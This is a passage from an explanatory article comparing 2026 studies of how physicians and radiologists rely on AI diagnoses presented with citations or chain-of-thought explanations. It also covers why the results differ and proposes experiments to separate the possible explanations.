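The problem may have been that the passages they checked could be accurate and about the disease the model named without showing that the answer was correct. If a model diagnosed pneumonia in the woman with chest pain, it could cite a guideline saying that pneumonia causes fever, cough and low oxygen. The doctor could confirm every word and still not know whether she had pneumonia or a clot. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system should indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

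### Why the radiology and citation results differ

The two 2026 experiments conflict less than they seem to. Physicians in the citation study gave up a right answer in 35% of all cases where CORA was wrong, and radiologists shown a chain of thought gave the model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. The 65% figure from Chanda and colleagues covers only decisions in which a physician found a citation supportive. If Spitzer and colleagues had asked the radiologists which explanations they found convincing, the error rate for wrong diagnoses with convincing explanations might have been just as high.

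Even the 35% and the 30% don't measure quite the same thing. The citation study's 35% counts only physicians who had already answered correctly. The radiologists gave no diagnosis before seeing the model's, so the 30% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. Without those initial diagnoses, nobody can calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance for the radiology study.

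Readers also had different things to check. A radiologist told that a scan shows a liver mass can look for it in the image. A physician given a textbook passage can confirm what it says about a disease, but must still judge whether it settles the question. This could explain why a chain of thought increased acceptance of correct diagnoses without a matching increase for wrong ones, while apparent citation support was associated with more acceptance of both. It would also fit the results on law school questions, where readers had everything they needed to check an explanation.

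This account is plausible, but the radiology data only partly support it. Radiologists shown a chain of thought accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the explanation contained errors and 90.8% when it didn't. If they had judged each diagnosis by the quality of its reasoning, they should have accepted fewer when the explanation contained errors. They may have checked the proposed diagnosis against the image and ignored faulty steps in the explanation. That check would still be useful, but the model's reasoning would account for less of the benefit.

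Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate these possibilities. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it, or only match its topic, and show some answers without a citation. A similar experiment could give radiologists the same diagnosis in every format, with sound reasoning for some cases and faulty reasoning for others. If the benefit comes from checking, faulty reasoning should make readers reject more wrong diagnoses, and a citation that only matches the topic shouldn't make them accept more.

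Citations are likely to be an even weaker guide when a model argues both sides, because it can cite sources accurately for each. For example, it could argue for a clot by citing a textbook passage on how a fast pulse and low oxygen are common in patients with a clot, and argue against a clot by citing a passage on how the same signs are common in pneumonia.
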